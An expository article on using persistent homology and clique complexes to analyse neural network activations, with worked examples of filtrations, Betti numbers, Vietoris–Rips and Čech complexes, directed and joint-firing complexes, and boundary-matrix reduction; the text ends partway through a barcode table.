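# Persistent homology and clique complexes for studying learned representations

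## Representations, graphs and holes: the basic concepts

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for describing the shape of data. It starts from a finite set of points or a graph with weighted edges. It joins points that lie close together, gradually loosens the definition of "close", and records which clusters, loops and enclosed cavities appear and how long each one lasts. Researchers have applied it to proteins, brain recordings, images and artificial neural networks. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, surveyed the work on neural networks and found that the largest share concerns neuron activity, ahead of studies of wiring, decision boundaries and training.

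### A table of activations and two ways to read it

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer with weights W, constants b and function φ turns the previous layer's output x into φ(Wx + b). The layer's activations form a vector with one entry per neuron, often thousands in total.

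A single activation vector is hard to interpret, so researchers run many inputs through the network and stack the vectors in a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at a given layer as this table. With N inputs and D neurons, the table has N rows, each holding the whole layer's response to one input, and D columns, each holding one neuron's responses to all the inputs. In language models, which process text in short pieces called tokens, each row often corresponds to a token.

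Each row of the table represents one input as a point in D-dimensional space, and the rows together form a point cloud. Two points are close together if the layer responds to their inputs in nearly the same way. *HOLE* (2025) builds such point clouds from activations to study how a network separates classes of input, and *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) does the same with tokens.

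Reading by columns turns every neuron into a vertex of a graph. The edge between two neurons then needs a weight, and the usual choice comes from their correlation across the inputs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) used correlation to compare neurons because it does not depend on the scale of their activations. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, convert it into a dissimilarity:

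d = 1 − |correlation|

The value d is 0 when one neuron's activation is an exact linear function of the other's, rising or falling, and 1 when the two have no linear relation. It is not strictly a distance, because a path through a third neuron can be shorter than the direct edge. Suppose neurons A and B are uncorrelated and vary equally, and C is their sum. Then C has a correlation of about 0.71 with each, so the path from A to B through C has length 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58, while the direct edge has length 1. Persistent homology can still use d, because its constructions need only a symmetric table of weights.

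The choice between rows and columns matters because rotation affects them differently. Rotating the whole point cloud preserves every distance between inputs, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, and so preserves every hole in the cloud. But it also mixes the columns and changes their correlations, so a graph of neurons depends on the axes along which the network happens to store its information. Distances between inputs also depend on details that need not affect the output, because stretching the space changes them, but a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the stretch and leave the network's output unchanged.

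The vertices need not be neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a difficulty that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss under the name polysemanticity. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a larger set of parts, with only a few parts in use for any one input. It approximates an activation vector x as

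x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

where M usually exceeds D and most of the coefficients f are zero. Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly the feature is active. Put these coefficients in the table in place of the neurons' activations, and the columns become features. The method has known weaknesses. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, and features that change with the random seed of the training run, among its failure modes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds that methods trained with labels often outperform it. A graph of features is thus partly a portrait of the autoencoder.

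### What a description by holes adds

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its twelve inputs are the hours on a clock face. For hour k, the first neuron outputs the cosine of 30k degrees and the second outputs the sine. The twelve rows of the activation table are then points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Any quantity that returns to its starting value, such as the time of day or the day of the week, could produce a similar ring. The columns of the same table give a graph with two vertices and a correlation of zero between them, which doesn't show the ring.

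Clustering, the most familiar way to describe a point cloud, reveals little about the ring. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so a procedure that links points within a chosen distance of each other finds twelve clusters if that distance is below 0.52 and one if it is above. *Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009) describes clustering as the statistical counterpart of splitting a space into its connected pieces, and the ring has only one piece.

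Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points vary most. Barez and colleagues trace its use on networks back to Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. On the ring, PCA returns two directions with equal variance, ½ each. A solid disc of radius 1.41, evenly covered with points, has the same two variances, so they can't distinguish it from the ring. A plot of the points would show the difference in this example, but a closed curve that winds through twenty dimensions can look like a tangle in any two-dimensional plot.

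A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property from the activations. Between about 2016 and 2019, many studies used probes to recover parts of speech, sentence length and similar properties from language networks. A probe on the ring could separate the hours on one half of the clock from those on the other without error, but it would do equally well if the points formed two separate clumps. A probe also requires a label that the researcher has thought of beforehand.

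The missing fact is that the points surround an empty region. One can step from neighbour to neighbour around it and return to the starting point without turning back. Topology is the study of properties like this, which survive bending and stretching. In Carlsson's example, the letters A and B are each in one piece, but A contains one loop and B contains two, in any typeface and at any size. The drawback of this robustness is that the number of loops carries no information about their size or meaning. Someone has to look up which inputs lie along the ring to learn that it stands for hours.

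### Simplices, boundaries and Betti numbers

Counting holes by computer requires a shape made of standard parts. A simplex is a set of vertices treated as a filled-in unit. One vertex is a point, two form an edge, three form a filled triangle, and four form a solid tetrahedron. A simplex with k + 1 vertices has dimension k. Its faces are the simplices on subsets of its vertices, so the faces of the triangle abc include the edges ab, bc and ac and the three corner points. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its members. An ordinary graph is a simplicial complex with nothing larger than an edge.

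Giusti, Ghrist and Bassett (2015), in *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, use an example of three brain cells to explain why the larger pieces are useful. In one case the cells fire in pairs but never all together, and in the other all three fire at once. A graph of pairwise relations has the same three edges in both cases, whereas a complex can have a hollow triangle for the first and a filled one for the second. Telling the cases apart requires data on triples. A clique complex is built from pairwise weights alone and fills every triangle whose three edges are present, so the smallest unfilled loop it can contain has four vertices.

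The calculation works modulo 2, which means that 1 + 1 = 0 and anything that occurs twice cancels. A chain is a sum of simplices of one dimension. The boundary of a simplex, written ∂, is the sum of its faces one dimension down:

∂(ab) = a + b

∂(abc) = ab + bc + ac

The boundary of a chain is the sum of the boundaries of its members. The path ab + bc has the boundary a + b + b + c = a + c, which consists of its two ends. A chain whose boundary is zero is called a cycle. The closed path ab + bc + ac is a cycle because each corner occurs twice in its boundary and cancels.

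Every boundary is a cycle. Algebraically, a hole is a cycle that is not the boundary of anything in the complex. If the triangle abc is filled, the path round its edge is its boundary and encloses no gap. If the triangle is hollow, the same path is still a cycle but no longer a boundary. Two cycles count as the same hole if their sum is a boundary. For example, two loops round a single gap together form the boundary of the strip between them. Homology in dimension k is the space of k-cycles with all boundaries treated as zero, and the Betti number βₖ is its dimension.

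Edelsbrunner and Harer, in *Persistent Homology*, give a formula that reduces the whole matter to counting:

βₖ = nₖ − rank ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁

Here nₖ is the number of k-simplices, and ∂ₖ is the matrix with a 1 wherever a simplex of dimension k − 1 is a face of one of dimension k. The rank is the number of independent columns. For the three edges of a triangle the matrix ∂₁ is:

| | ab | bc | ac |
|---|---|---|---|
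| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Modulo 2 the first two columns add up to the third, so the rank is 2. Vertices have no boundary, so ∂₀ has rank 0. The hollow triangle has three vertices, three edges and no 2-simplex:

β₀ = 3 − 0 − 2 = 1

β₁ = 3 − 2 − 0 = 1

The hollow triangle has one component and one loop, so its Betti numbers (β₀, β₁) are (1, 1). Filling the triangle adds one 2-simplex. The matrix ∂₂ then has a single column of three 1s, so its rank is 1. This leaves β₀ at 1 but reduces β₁ to 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the Betti numbers become (1, 0).

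The same arithmetic finds cavities. The surface of a tetrahedron has four vertices, six edges and four triangles, and both boundary matrices have rank 3. This gives β₀ = 4 − 3 = 1, β₁ = 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 and β₂ = 4 − 3 = 1: one component, no loops that remain open, and one enclosed hollow. Some standard shapes have these values:

| Shape | β₀ (components) | β₁ (loops) | β₂ (cavities) |
|---|---|---|---|
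| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The torus is the surface of a doughnut. One of its loops runs round the tube, and the other runs the long way round the central hole. Neither loop is the edge of a patch of the surface, and neither can be deformed into the other. The cavity is the space inside the tube. Betti numbers do not always identify a shape. The Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside, has the same Betti numbers as the torus when they are computed with coefficients modulo 2.

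### From a single threshold to persistence

Joining every pair of clock points within a chosen distance of each other produces a complex. At a distance of 0.6, only neighbours join, which gives a hollow twelve-sided polygon with Betti numbers (1, 1). Real activations are less regular. If one point is slightly out of place, the polygon has a gap at 0.6 and the loop is no longer counted, although it may reappear at 0.7. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single distance by tracking holes through a filtration, the growing sequence of complexes formed as the distance increases.

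Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian (2002), in *Topological Persistence and Simplification*, defined the persistence of a hole as how long it survives in such a sequence, and gave a fast algorithm to compute it. They tested it on gramicidin A, a small protein that forms a channel through cell membranes. The filtration contained many short-lived loops, and after they removed those below a chosen persistence, the one that remained was the channel. Others had found parts of the idea earlier. *A Brief History of Persistence* (Perea, 2018) cites Patrizio Frosini's 1992 work on comparing shapes and Vanessa Robins's 1999 work on inferring the form of a dynamical system's attractor from finite data. Frosini's size functions coincide with persistent homology in dimension 0, according to *An axiomatic treatment of Persistent Homology* (2024), and mathematicians later recognised the same idea in work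 by Morse and Barannikov. Around 2005, Zomorodian and Carlsson reformulated the theory algebraically, which made it possible to compute persistence for complexes of any dimension.

### Three tests for a topological summary

Every table of activations has Betti numbers at every threshold, but so does a table of random numbers. Three questions help decide whether a topological summary is informative about a network.

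One test of a topological feature is whether it predicts something about the inputs or the network's behaviour. Ballester and colleagues used their graphs of correlated neurons to try to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data, without using any new data. Their predictions were competitive with those of the winners of a public contest on the same problem. The summaries that worked best were averages and standard deviations of the thresholds at which holes appear and vanish, so the success does not depend on any particular loop that one could interpret.

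A topological summary can be compared with chance and with simpler measures. The usual check on chance is a null model, such as the same correlations in shuffled order. Giusti and colleagues describe such a check on recordings of 88 cells in the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. The Betti numbers differed sharply from those of the shuffled data but resembled those of random points in ordinary space, with edge weights that fall with distance. This is evidence that the correlations have a geometric organisation, but it gives no reason to single out any one hole. Even a summary that differs from the shuffled data is redundant if the average correlation or the variance along a few principal components predicts just as well.

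Prediction cannot show whether the network uses the structure that the summary describes, because a pattern may accompany a computation without playing a part in it. Probes have the same problem, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists distinguishing causal features from merely correlated ones among its unsolved questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise requires researchers to show that the features found by sparse autoencoders mediate behaviour, however convincing they look. Shape alone is weak evidence of function, because two networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. Researchers can test function more directly by suppressing part of the activity (ablation) or moving an activation vector while the network runs (steering). On the clock ring, a researcher could rotate the vector for three o'clock by 30 degrees and check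 whether the network now answers as if the time were four. Even if it does, the later layers might depend on the sine and cosine as two separate quantities, and whether the points form a closed loop might not affect the answer.

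## How a weighted graph becomes a clique complex

The construction starts with one weight for every pair of vertices. It converts the weights into dissimilarities and draws an edge between any two vertices whose dissimilarity is at or below a chosen threshold. A clique is a group of vertices in the resulting graph in which every pair shares an edge. Each clique becomes a simplex, and together the simplices form the clique complex, also called a flag complex. Raising the threshold adds edges, which complete more cliques and enlarge the complex. *Persistent reachability homology in machine learning applications* (2025) describes this sequence of clique complexes as the usual way to get from a weighted graph to persistent homology.

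### Four neurons, step by step

Suppose four neurons A, B, C and D have these correlations across a set of inputs: AB 0.50, BC 0.45, CD 0.40, DA 0.35, AC 0.10 and BD 0.05. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the absolute correlation. As the threshold rises from zero, the simplices enter in this order:

| Threshold | What enters | Components (β₀) | Loops (β₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 4 | 0 |
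| 0.50 | AB | 3 | 0 |
| 0.55 | BC | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | CD | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | DA | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | AC, ABC, ACD | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | BD, ABD, BCD, ABCD | 1 | 0 |

The first three edges link the neurons into a chain. At 0.65 the edge DA joins the ends of the chain, and the four edges form a hollow square. The counting formula gives β₁ = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1. At 0.90 the diagonal edge AC completes two cliques, ABC and ACD, whose triangles fill the square. The formula now gives β₁ = 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The last edge, BD, completes two more triangles and the clique of all four neurons. The solid tetrahedron enters at the same threshold as its last two faces, so a hollow tetrahedron never occurs.

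The loop appears because each neuron correlates with two neighbours and hardly at all with the neuron opposite. Neurons that respond to overlapping parts of a cycle, such as the 24-hour day, could produce this pattern, but so could other arrangements.

A simplex enters with its last edge. Heo, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Persistent Homology with Path-Representable Distances on Graph Data*, write the rule as a formula:

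f(σ) = the largest d(v, w) over all pairs of vertices v, w in σ

Each vertex has the value 0. For the triangle ABC, the three dissimilarities are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, so f(ABC) is the largest of them, 0.90. A clique complex whose simplices have these values is a weighted clique complex.

To define a filtration, the values must satisfy f(σ) ≤ f(τ) whenever σ is a face of τ (Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues, 2019, *Computing persistent homology of directed flag complexes*). The rule above always meets this condition, because a simplex contains all the edges of its faces, so its maximum edge weight is at least as large as theirs. No simplex can therefore appear before its faces, so the simplices present at any threshold form a complex. Simplices are never removed as the threshold rises, so each complex contains the ones before it. If every pair of vertices has a weight, the final complex is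 a single solid simplex, and every loop has been filled by then.

The result for these neurons depends on the cutoff. Keeping correlations of at least 0.40 gives a chain, at least 0.30 gives a loop, and at least 0.10 gives a filled square. The filtration contains all three, along with the range of cutoffs that produces each. Giusti and colleagues give a similar warning about counting components at a single threshold. They plot the number of components against the threshold for a homogeneous network and a modular one. The curves differ, but at certain thresholds the counts are close enough that the networks could seem to have the same structure.

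Researchers who sweep through the thresholds still have to decide how to measure similarity, what to do with negative correlations, and how large a clique to include. The limit on clique size is usually practical, since a hundred neurons have 161,700 possible triangles and about 3.9 million possible tetrahedra. Detecting loops requires only simplices up to triangles, while detecting cavities also requires tetrahedra.

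### Which loops count as holes

*Topological strata of weighted complex networks* (Petri, Scolamiero and colleagues, 2013) introduced this construction for weighted networks as the weight rank clique filtration. The filtration ranks the edges from strongest to weakest and builds the clique complex after each step down the ranking. For the four neurons, it produces the sequence in the table, with rank 1 in place of 0.50, rank 2 in place of 0.55, and so on. The loop appears at rank 4 and fills at rank 5.

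Petri and colleagues look for weighted holes. A weighted hole is a loop whose edges all have weight at least ω, while every edge that would cut across it is weaker. The square is an example, because its edges have weights of at least 0.35 and its diagonals have weights of 0.10 and 0.05. In their data on US air passengers, one such loop runs from New York to the east coast and three large European networks, and it persists for a long time because few links cross the Atlantic.

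A loop without shortcuts can still be filled through a vertex that lies off the loop. For example, if a fifth neuron E has a correlation of 0.60 with each of the other four, the triangles ABE, BCE, CDE and DAE enter at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. When DA completes the square, these four triangles cover it like the sides of a tent, and β₁ stays at zero even though the correlations among A, B, C and D have not changed. A hole therefore depends on the whole set of vertices, and leaving a well-connected neuron out of the analysis can create one.

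The smallest loop has four vertices, and higher-dimensional holes need more. In *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices*, Curto, Giusti and Itskov (2015) build each minimal example from the previous one. They start with two unjoined vertices. Adding two more that are joined to both of the first two, but not to each other, gives the square. Adding another unjoined pair, with each vertex joined to all four corners of the square, gives the octahedron, whose eight triangles enclose a cavity. In general, a hole of dimension m needs at least 2(m + 1) vertices, so a cavity needs at least six neurons.

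Small loops of this kind occur in real data. In *Cliques and Cavities in the Human Connectome*, Sizemore, Giusti and colleagues (2016) built a network of 83 brain regions and weighted each edge by the density of the nerve tracts between the two regions. The earliest long-lived loop joins four regions, the thalamus and caudate nucleus of each hemisphere. It appears when the graph has roughly the ten strongest of its 3,403 possible edges, or 0.3%.

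A loop's lifetime is harder to interpret in a network than in a point cloud, where researchers usually treat long-lived holes as the signal. Petri and colleagues argue that short-lived loops can be more informative in networks, because random networks contain long-lived loops at every scale. In their air traffic network for 2000, the average loop lasted for 0.160 of the filtration, compared with 0.405 after they shuffled the weights. In their gene network, which they placed in the same class, loops instead lasted longer before shuffling (0.515) than after it (0.020). A loop's lifetime means little without a comparison to a shuffled version of the same network.

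### Keeping only the order of the weights

A correlation of 0.50 is not twice as much of anything as a correlation of 0.25, and another researcher might prefer the squared correlation, which measures shared variance. Squaring turns the six values into 0.25, 0.2025, 0.16, 0.1225, 0.01 and 0.0025. They are still in the same order, so the edges enter in the same order and complete the same cliques. Only the thresholds attached to them change:

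| Scale | Loop appears | Loop fills | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus absolute correlation | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 1 minus squared correlation | 0.8775 | 0.99 | 0.1125 |
| 1 minus absolute correlation divided by the largest | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rank of the edge | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Edge density | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

*Enhancing structural to functional brain network prediction using topological graph learning* uses the version that divides by the largest weight, where the weights are the strengths of connections between brain regions. Edge density is the number of edges present divided by the number possible, here 4/6 and 5/6. The loop is the same in every row, but its length on the value scales ranges from 0.1125 to 0.50. A bar may therefore look long because of the units.

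Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, discard the values for this reason. They argue that measurements in neuroscience often relate to the quantity of interest through an unknown increasing function. Applying such a function to the entries of a matrix changes its eigenvalues, which are the usual summary of a matrix. They show this by applying 1 − e^(−30x) to the entries of a random 500 × 500 matrix. The original eigenvalues follow the semicircular distribution that theory predicts for random matrices, but the transformed matrix's eigenvalues differ from it so much that one could mistake the matrix for a structured one.

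The order complex of a symmetric matrix keeps only the order of its off-diagonal entries. Despite its name, it is a sequence of graphs. The first has no edges, the next has the edge with the largest entry, and each later one adds the edge with the next-largest, until every pair of vertices is joined. Anything computed from the sequence, including the clique complexes and their holes, therefore depends only on that order. Curto and colleagues prove that two symmetric matrices have the same order complex exactly when an increasing function turns the off-diagonal entries of one into those of the other. An increasing function preserves order, so it preserves the order complex. Conversely, if two matrices have the same order complex, we can match their off-diagonal entries by rank and interpolate linearly between the matched pairs. The resulting function is increasing because the ranks agree.

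The order alone still contains a good deal of geometric information. If the three shortest distances in a set of points all involve the same point, the points cannot lie on a line. On a line, two of the three neighbours would be on the same side of that point, and they would be closer to each other than the farther one is to it. Curto and colleagues use this argument to show that some orders of entries require at least two dimensions. They also prove that N points in N − 1 dimensions can realise any order without ties. The four neurons need only two dimensions, since a slightly irregular square has all its sides shorter than its diagonals.

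Using ranks also has disadvantages. If the correlation of A and C were 0.34 instead of 0.10, the loop would last only from 0.65 to 0.66 on the original scale, a difference that measurement error could easily produce. In ranks it would still run from 4 to 5. *Insights into Brain Architectures from the Homological Scaffolds of Functional Connectivity Networks* appeals to theorems showing that small errors in the weights change births and deaths by similarly small amounts at most. Those limits apply to the values but not to the ranks, because a tiny error can move an edge past dozens of others in rank where many weights are nearly equal.

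Ties also need a rule, because tied edges enter together on a value scale but a ranking has to put them in some order. Sizemore, Giusti and Bassett (2015), in *Classification of weighted networks through mesoscale homological features*, break ties in their model networks by adding random noise between 0 and 0.001 to each weight. The choice can matter even with four neurons. If all six correlations among them are equal, the value scale gives no loop. With random tie-breaking, the first four edges form a square in 3 of the 15 possible selections, so a loop appears one time in five. The chance is the same when six different weights come in a random order.

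### Positive and negative correlations

Taking the absolute value can change the order of the correlations, because it moves strong negative ones from the bottom to near the top. Suppose the correlation of A and C is −0.20 instead of 0.10, and the other five stay the same. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the absolute correlation, AC has a dissimilarity of 0.80 and is the next edge to enter after the square forms. It fills the square, so the loop lasts from 0.65 to 0.80.

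Under 1 minus the signed correlation, AC has a dissimilarity of 1.20 and enters last. The other diagonal, BD, now enters before it, at 0.95, and fills the square with the triangles ABD and BCD. The loop lasts from 0.65 to 0.95, twice as long as under the other rule. Replacing the dissimilarities with their ranks removes this difference, because the loop then lasts from the fourth edge to the fifth under both rules, although the fifth edge is a different diagonal in each.

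If A is always high when C is low, each predicts the other perfectly, and the absolute correlation treats them as alike. That suits a study of which neurons carry the same information, but a study of which neurons are active together has reason to use the signed correlation, which keeps A and C apart. *Insights into Brain Architectures* describes the weight rank clique filtration as designed for fully connected networks with signed weights and sorts edges "in descending order of magnitude". If some weights are negative, the order depends on whether magnitude means the value or its absolute value.

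Some researchers leave out negative edges. *Enhancing structural to functional brain network prediction*, for example, draws edges only where the weight is positive. With correlations, this can produce loops that never fill. If the diagonals AC and BD were both negative and no other neuron covered the square, it would stay open however far the threshold rose, and dropping those edges would be the reason for its infinite bar.

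### Distances: Vietoris–Rips and Čech complexes

When the vertices are points and the weights are the distances between them, the same construction gives the Vietoris–Rips complex. A set of points becomes a simplex once its two farthest points lie within the threshold. Leopold Vietoris introduced the complex in the 1920s to extend homology to spaces defined by distances, and Eliyahu Rips later used it to study infinite groups. The construction needs distances but no coordinates, so it works for points in any number of dimensions. Some authors draw an edge when balls of radius ε around two points meet, so their thresholds are half those stated as distances.

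The Čech complex uses the same balls but includes a simplex only when the balls around all its points share a common point. Take three points in the plane at distance 1 from one another. At radius 0.5 the three discs touch in pairs, which fills the Vietoris–Rips triangle. A small gap remains in the middle until the radius reaches about 0.58, when the Čech complex fills the triangle too.

With this extra condition, the nerve theorem guarantees that the Čech complex has the same holes as the region the balls cover, whereas the Vietoris–Rips complex may have different holes. On the ring of twelve clock points from the previous section, both complexes form the loop when neighbours connect, at a distance of 0.52. The Vietoris–Rips loop fills at 1.73, when three points spaced a third of the way round the ring form a triangle. The Čech loop lasts until the balls reach the centre, at radius 1, which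 corresponds to a distance of 2.

The Vietoris–Rips complex can also contain holes that do not reflect the arrangement of the points. At distance thresholds between 1.93 and 2, every pair of clock points has an edge except the six opposite pairs. This is the minimal graph that Curto and colleagues give for a hole of dimension 5, although all twelve points lie in a plane. The Čech complex of points in a plane, by contrast, has no holes above dimension 1.

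Most software nevertheless uses the Vietoris–Rips complex, since checking pairs of points takes much less computation than checking whether whole groups of balls intersect. For points in Euclidean space, the Čech complex at radius r lies inside the Vietoris–Rips complex at distance 2r, which lies inside the Čech complex at radius 1.42r. A Čech hole that survives as the radius grows from r to 1.42r must therefore also appear in the Vietoris–Rips complex. With correlations between neurons, there are no balls to intersect unless the neurons are first placed in a space.

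A graph's paths can also define distances between its vertices. Replacing each weight with the length of the shortest path between the edge's endpoints ensures that no detour is shorter than the direct edge. This can reorder the edges, which a simple change of scale would not do. Heo and colleagues compare this rule with one that first finds the path with the fewest edges and then adds up its weights. In one of their examples, the direct edge between two vertices has length 5 and a detour through a third has length 4. The shortest-path rule gives one loop, from 3 to 4, while the fewest-edges rule gives the same loop and another from 4 to 5. They prove that every loop under the shortest-path rule has a partner under the fewest-edges rule that appears at the same value and fills no earlier. In the four-neuron example, every direct edge is already shorter than any detour, so the shortest-path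 rule leaves the filtration unchanged.

### Directed graphs

Correlation is symmetric, but some weights have a direction. Switching off neuron A may affect neuron B more or less than switching off B affects A, so complexes built from such ablations use directed edges. Lütgehetmann and colleagues define a directed clique as an ordered list of vertices in which every vertex has an edge to each one after it. The first vertex is called the source and the last the sink. The edges A→B, B→C and A→C form a directed clique, so the triangle is filled. The edges A→B, B→C and C→A form a cycle with no source or sink, so the triangle remains a hole, as *PETLS* (2025) points out. The smallest loop therefore has three vertices, instead of four as in an undirected clique complex.

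*Directed Q-Analysis and Directed Higher-Order Connectivity on Digraphs* (2026) notes that a pair of vertices with edges in both directions spans two different directed cliques. In the complex, these are two separate edges between the same endpoints, and together they form a loop. A network with many two-way connections can have many such loops unless larger cliques fill them.

The definition also suggests a way to list the cliques of a large graph. The search starts at a vertex and finds every vertex that it points to. For each of these, it keeps only the targets that both vertices share, and it continues until no shared targets remain. Flagser, a program by Lütgehetmann and colleagues, runs this search from every vertex. On a reconstructed column of rat cortex with about 30,000 neurons and 8 million connections, it builds the directed complex in under 30 seconds on a laptop. Calculating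 the holes, even approximately, takes a few hours on a computing cluster.

Chowdhury and Mémoli (2016), in *A functorial Dowker theorem and persistent homology of asymmetric networks*, point out that the ordinary Vietoris–Rips rule loses the direction of directed weights because it uses only the larger of the two weights between each pair of vertices. Suppose the edges from A to B, B to C and C to A have weight 1, and the reverse edges have weight 2. The larger weight is 2 for every pair, so all three edges and the triangle enter together and no loop appears. Chowdhury and Mémoli recommend the Dowker complex instead, in which a group of vertices enters when some vertex, possibly one of the group, can be reached from every member by an edge with weight at most the threshold. Each vertex reaches itself with weight 0. At threshold 1, A and B both reach B, B and C both reach C, and C and A both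 reach A, but no vertex is reached by all three. The three edges therefore form a loop, which the triangle fills when the threshold rises to 2.

### When pairs do not imply a group

The four-neuron complex uses only pairwise weights, so it fills triangle ABC at 0.90 even if A, B and C are never all active at the same time.

Suppose a network processes 1,000 inputs. Only neurons A and B are active on 100 of them, only B and C on another 100, and only A and C on another 100. None of the three is active on the remaining 700. If an active neuron outputs 1 and an inactive one 0, each pair has a correlation of 0.375. The three edges and the triangle all enter at 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, so the clique complex never has a loop, even though the three neurons never fire together.

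In another case, all three neurons fire together on 100 inputs and each one fires alone on another 100. Each neuron is still active on 200 inputs and each pair on 100, so the correlations are again 0.375 and the clique complex is the same as before.

A complex built from joint firing distinguishes the two cases. It includes a group of neurons as a simplex only if at least one input activates them all. The first set of inputs produces three edges and no triangle, so the complex has a loop, while the second produces the filled triangle. This complex is called the nerve of the sets of inputs that activate each neuron, because it records which of those sets overlap. The Čech complex is the nerve of a collection of balls, so joint firing differs from pairwise links in the same way that the Čech complex differs from the Vietoris–Rips complex.

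A single complex of this kind is fragile because one chance input that activates all three neurons would fill the triangle. Ellis and Klein (2012), in *Describing High-Order Statistical Dependence Using "Concurrence Topology"*, add a filtration by counting how often each group is active. At frequency level f, the complex contains every group that is active together at least f times, and f decreases from its highest value. A group can't be active more often than any of its subgroups, so its faces enter no later than it does. They illustrate the method with three small datasets that have the same activity counts for each variable and each pair. In all three, each pair of the variables X, Y and Z is active together twice. If all three variables are never active together, the loop appears at level 2 and stays open at level 1. If they are active together once, the loop fills at level 1. If they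 are active together twice, there is no loop at either level.

If both complexes have an edge wherever two neurons fire together at least once, the joint-firing complex has the same triangles as the clique complex or fewer. Any loop in the clique complex is therefore also a loop in the joint-firing complex, though the clique complex can miss loops that the joint-firing complex has. This does not hold for cavities. If six neurons have the edges of an octahedron but the neurons in some of its triangles never fire together, the clique complex still encloses a cavity that the joint-firing complex may lack.

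Identifying joint firing requires a definition of "active", which brings back the kind of cutoff that the filtration was meant to avoid. Ellis and Klein had to convert their brain scans to zeros and ones before they could use the method. Sparse autoencoder features suit the method better, because most of them are exactly zero on any input. Large groups are also difficult, because an input that activates 60 features adds a simplex with more than 10¹⁸ faces, though finding loops requires only its 34,220 triangles and their edges.

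We can also exchange the roles of neurons and inputs, so that the inputs are the vertices and a group of inputs forms a simplex if some neuron is active on all of them. In the example without joint firing, each neuron then produces a simplex on 200 inputs. Any two of these simplices share 100 inputs, but no input belongs to all three, so they form a ring with one loop, like the hollow triangle of neurons. Clifford Dowker proved in 1952 that the two complexes have the same Betti numbers in every dimension for any table of which neurons are active on which inputs. Chowdhury and Mémoli extend the result to filtrations. If a researcher gradually lowers the activation that counts as active, the two complexes have the same barcode. Complexes built from correlations or distances need not agree in this way, as the clock example showed.

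## How a barcode is computed and summarised

Betti numbers describe one complex at a time. For the four neurons, they give one loop at a threshold of 0.70 and one at 0.80, but do not show whether it is the same loop. The persistent homology algorithm determines whether it is by pairing the simplex that creates each hole with the simplex that fills it.

### Reducing the boundary matrix

The calculation starts by putting all the simplices in one list. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, give two rules for the order: a simplex comes after all its faces, and after everything that entered the filtration at a lower threshold. Any order that obeys both will do. For the four neurons, one such order is:

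A, B, C, D, AB, BC, CD, DA, AC, ABC, ACD, BD, ABD, BCD, ABCD

The boundary matrix has a row and a column for each simplex in this order, and combines the matrices ∂ₖ from the first section into one. Most of the 15 × 15 matrix is empty, so it is easier to look at it in blocks. The edges have these columns:

| | AB | BC | CD | DA | AC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
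| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm goes through the columns from left to right and finds the lowest 1 in each. If an earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row, the algorithm adds that column to the current one, modulo 2. It repeats this until no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row as the current column, or the current column contains only zeros.

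The columns AB, BC and CD have their lowest 1s in rows B, C and D, so they stay as they are. DA has its lowest 1 in row D, as CD does. Adding CD leaves A + C, adding BC leaves A + B, and adding AB leaves zero. The columns AC and BD also reduce to zero.

The triangles have these columns:

| | ABC | ACD | ABD | BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
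| DA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Column ABC has its lowest 1 in row AC. Column ACD does too, so the algorithm adds column ABC to it, which gives AB + BC + CD + DA, with the lowest 1 in row DA. Column ABD has its lowest 1 in row BD. The algorithm reduces column BCD to zero by adding column ABD and then the reduced column ACD. The tetrahedron's column has its lowest 1 in row BCD.

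A column that reduces to zero belongs to a simplex that creates a hole. Any other column belongs to a simplex that fills one, and the row of its lowest 1 gives the simplex that created that hole. Vertices have empty columns, so each creates a component.

| Created by | Filled by | Dimension | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0 | 0 to infinity |
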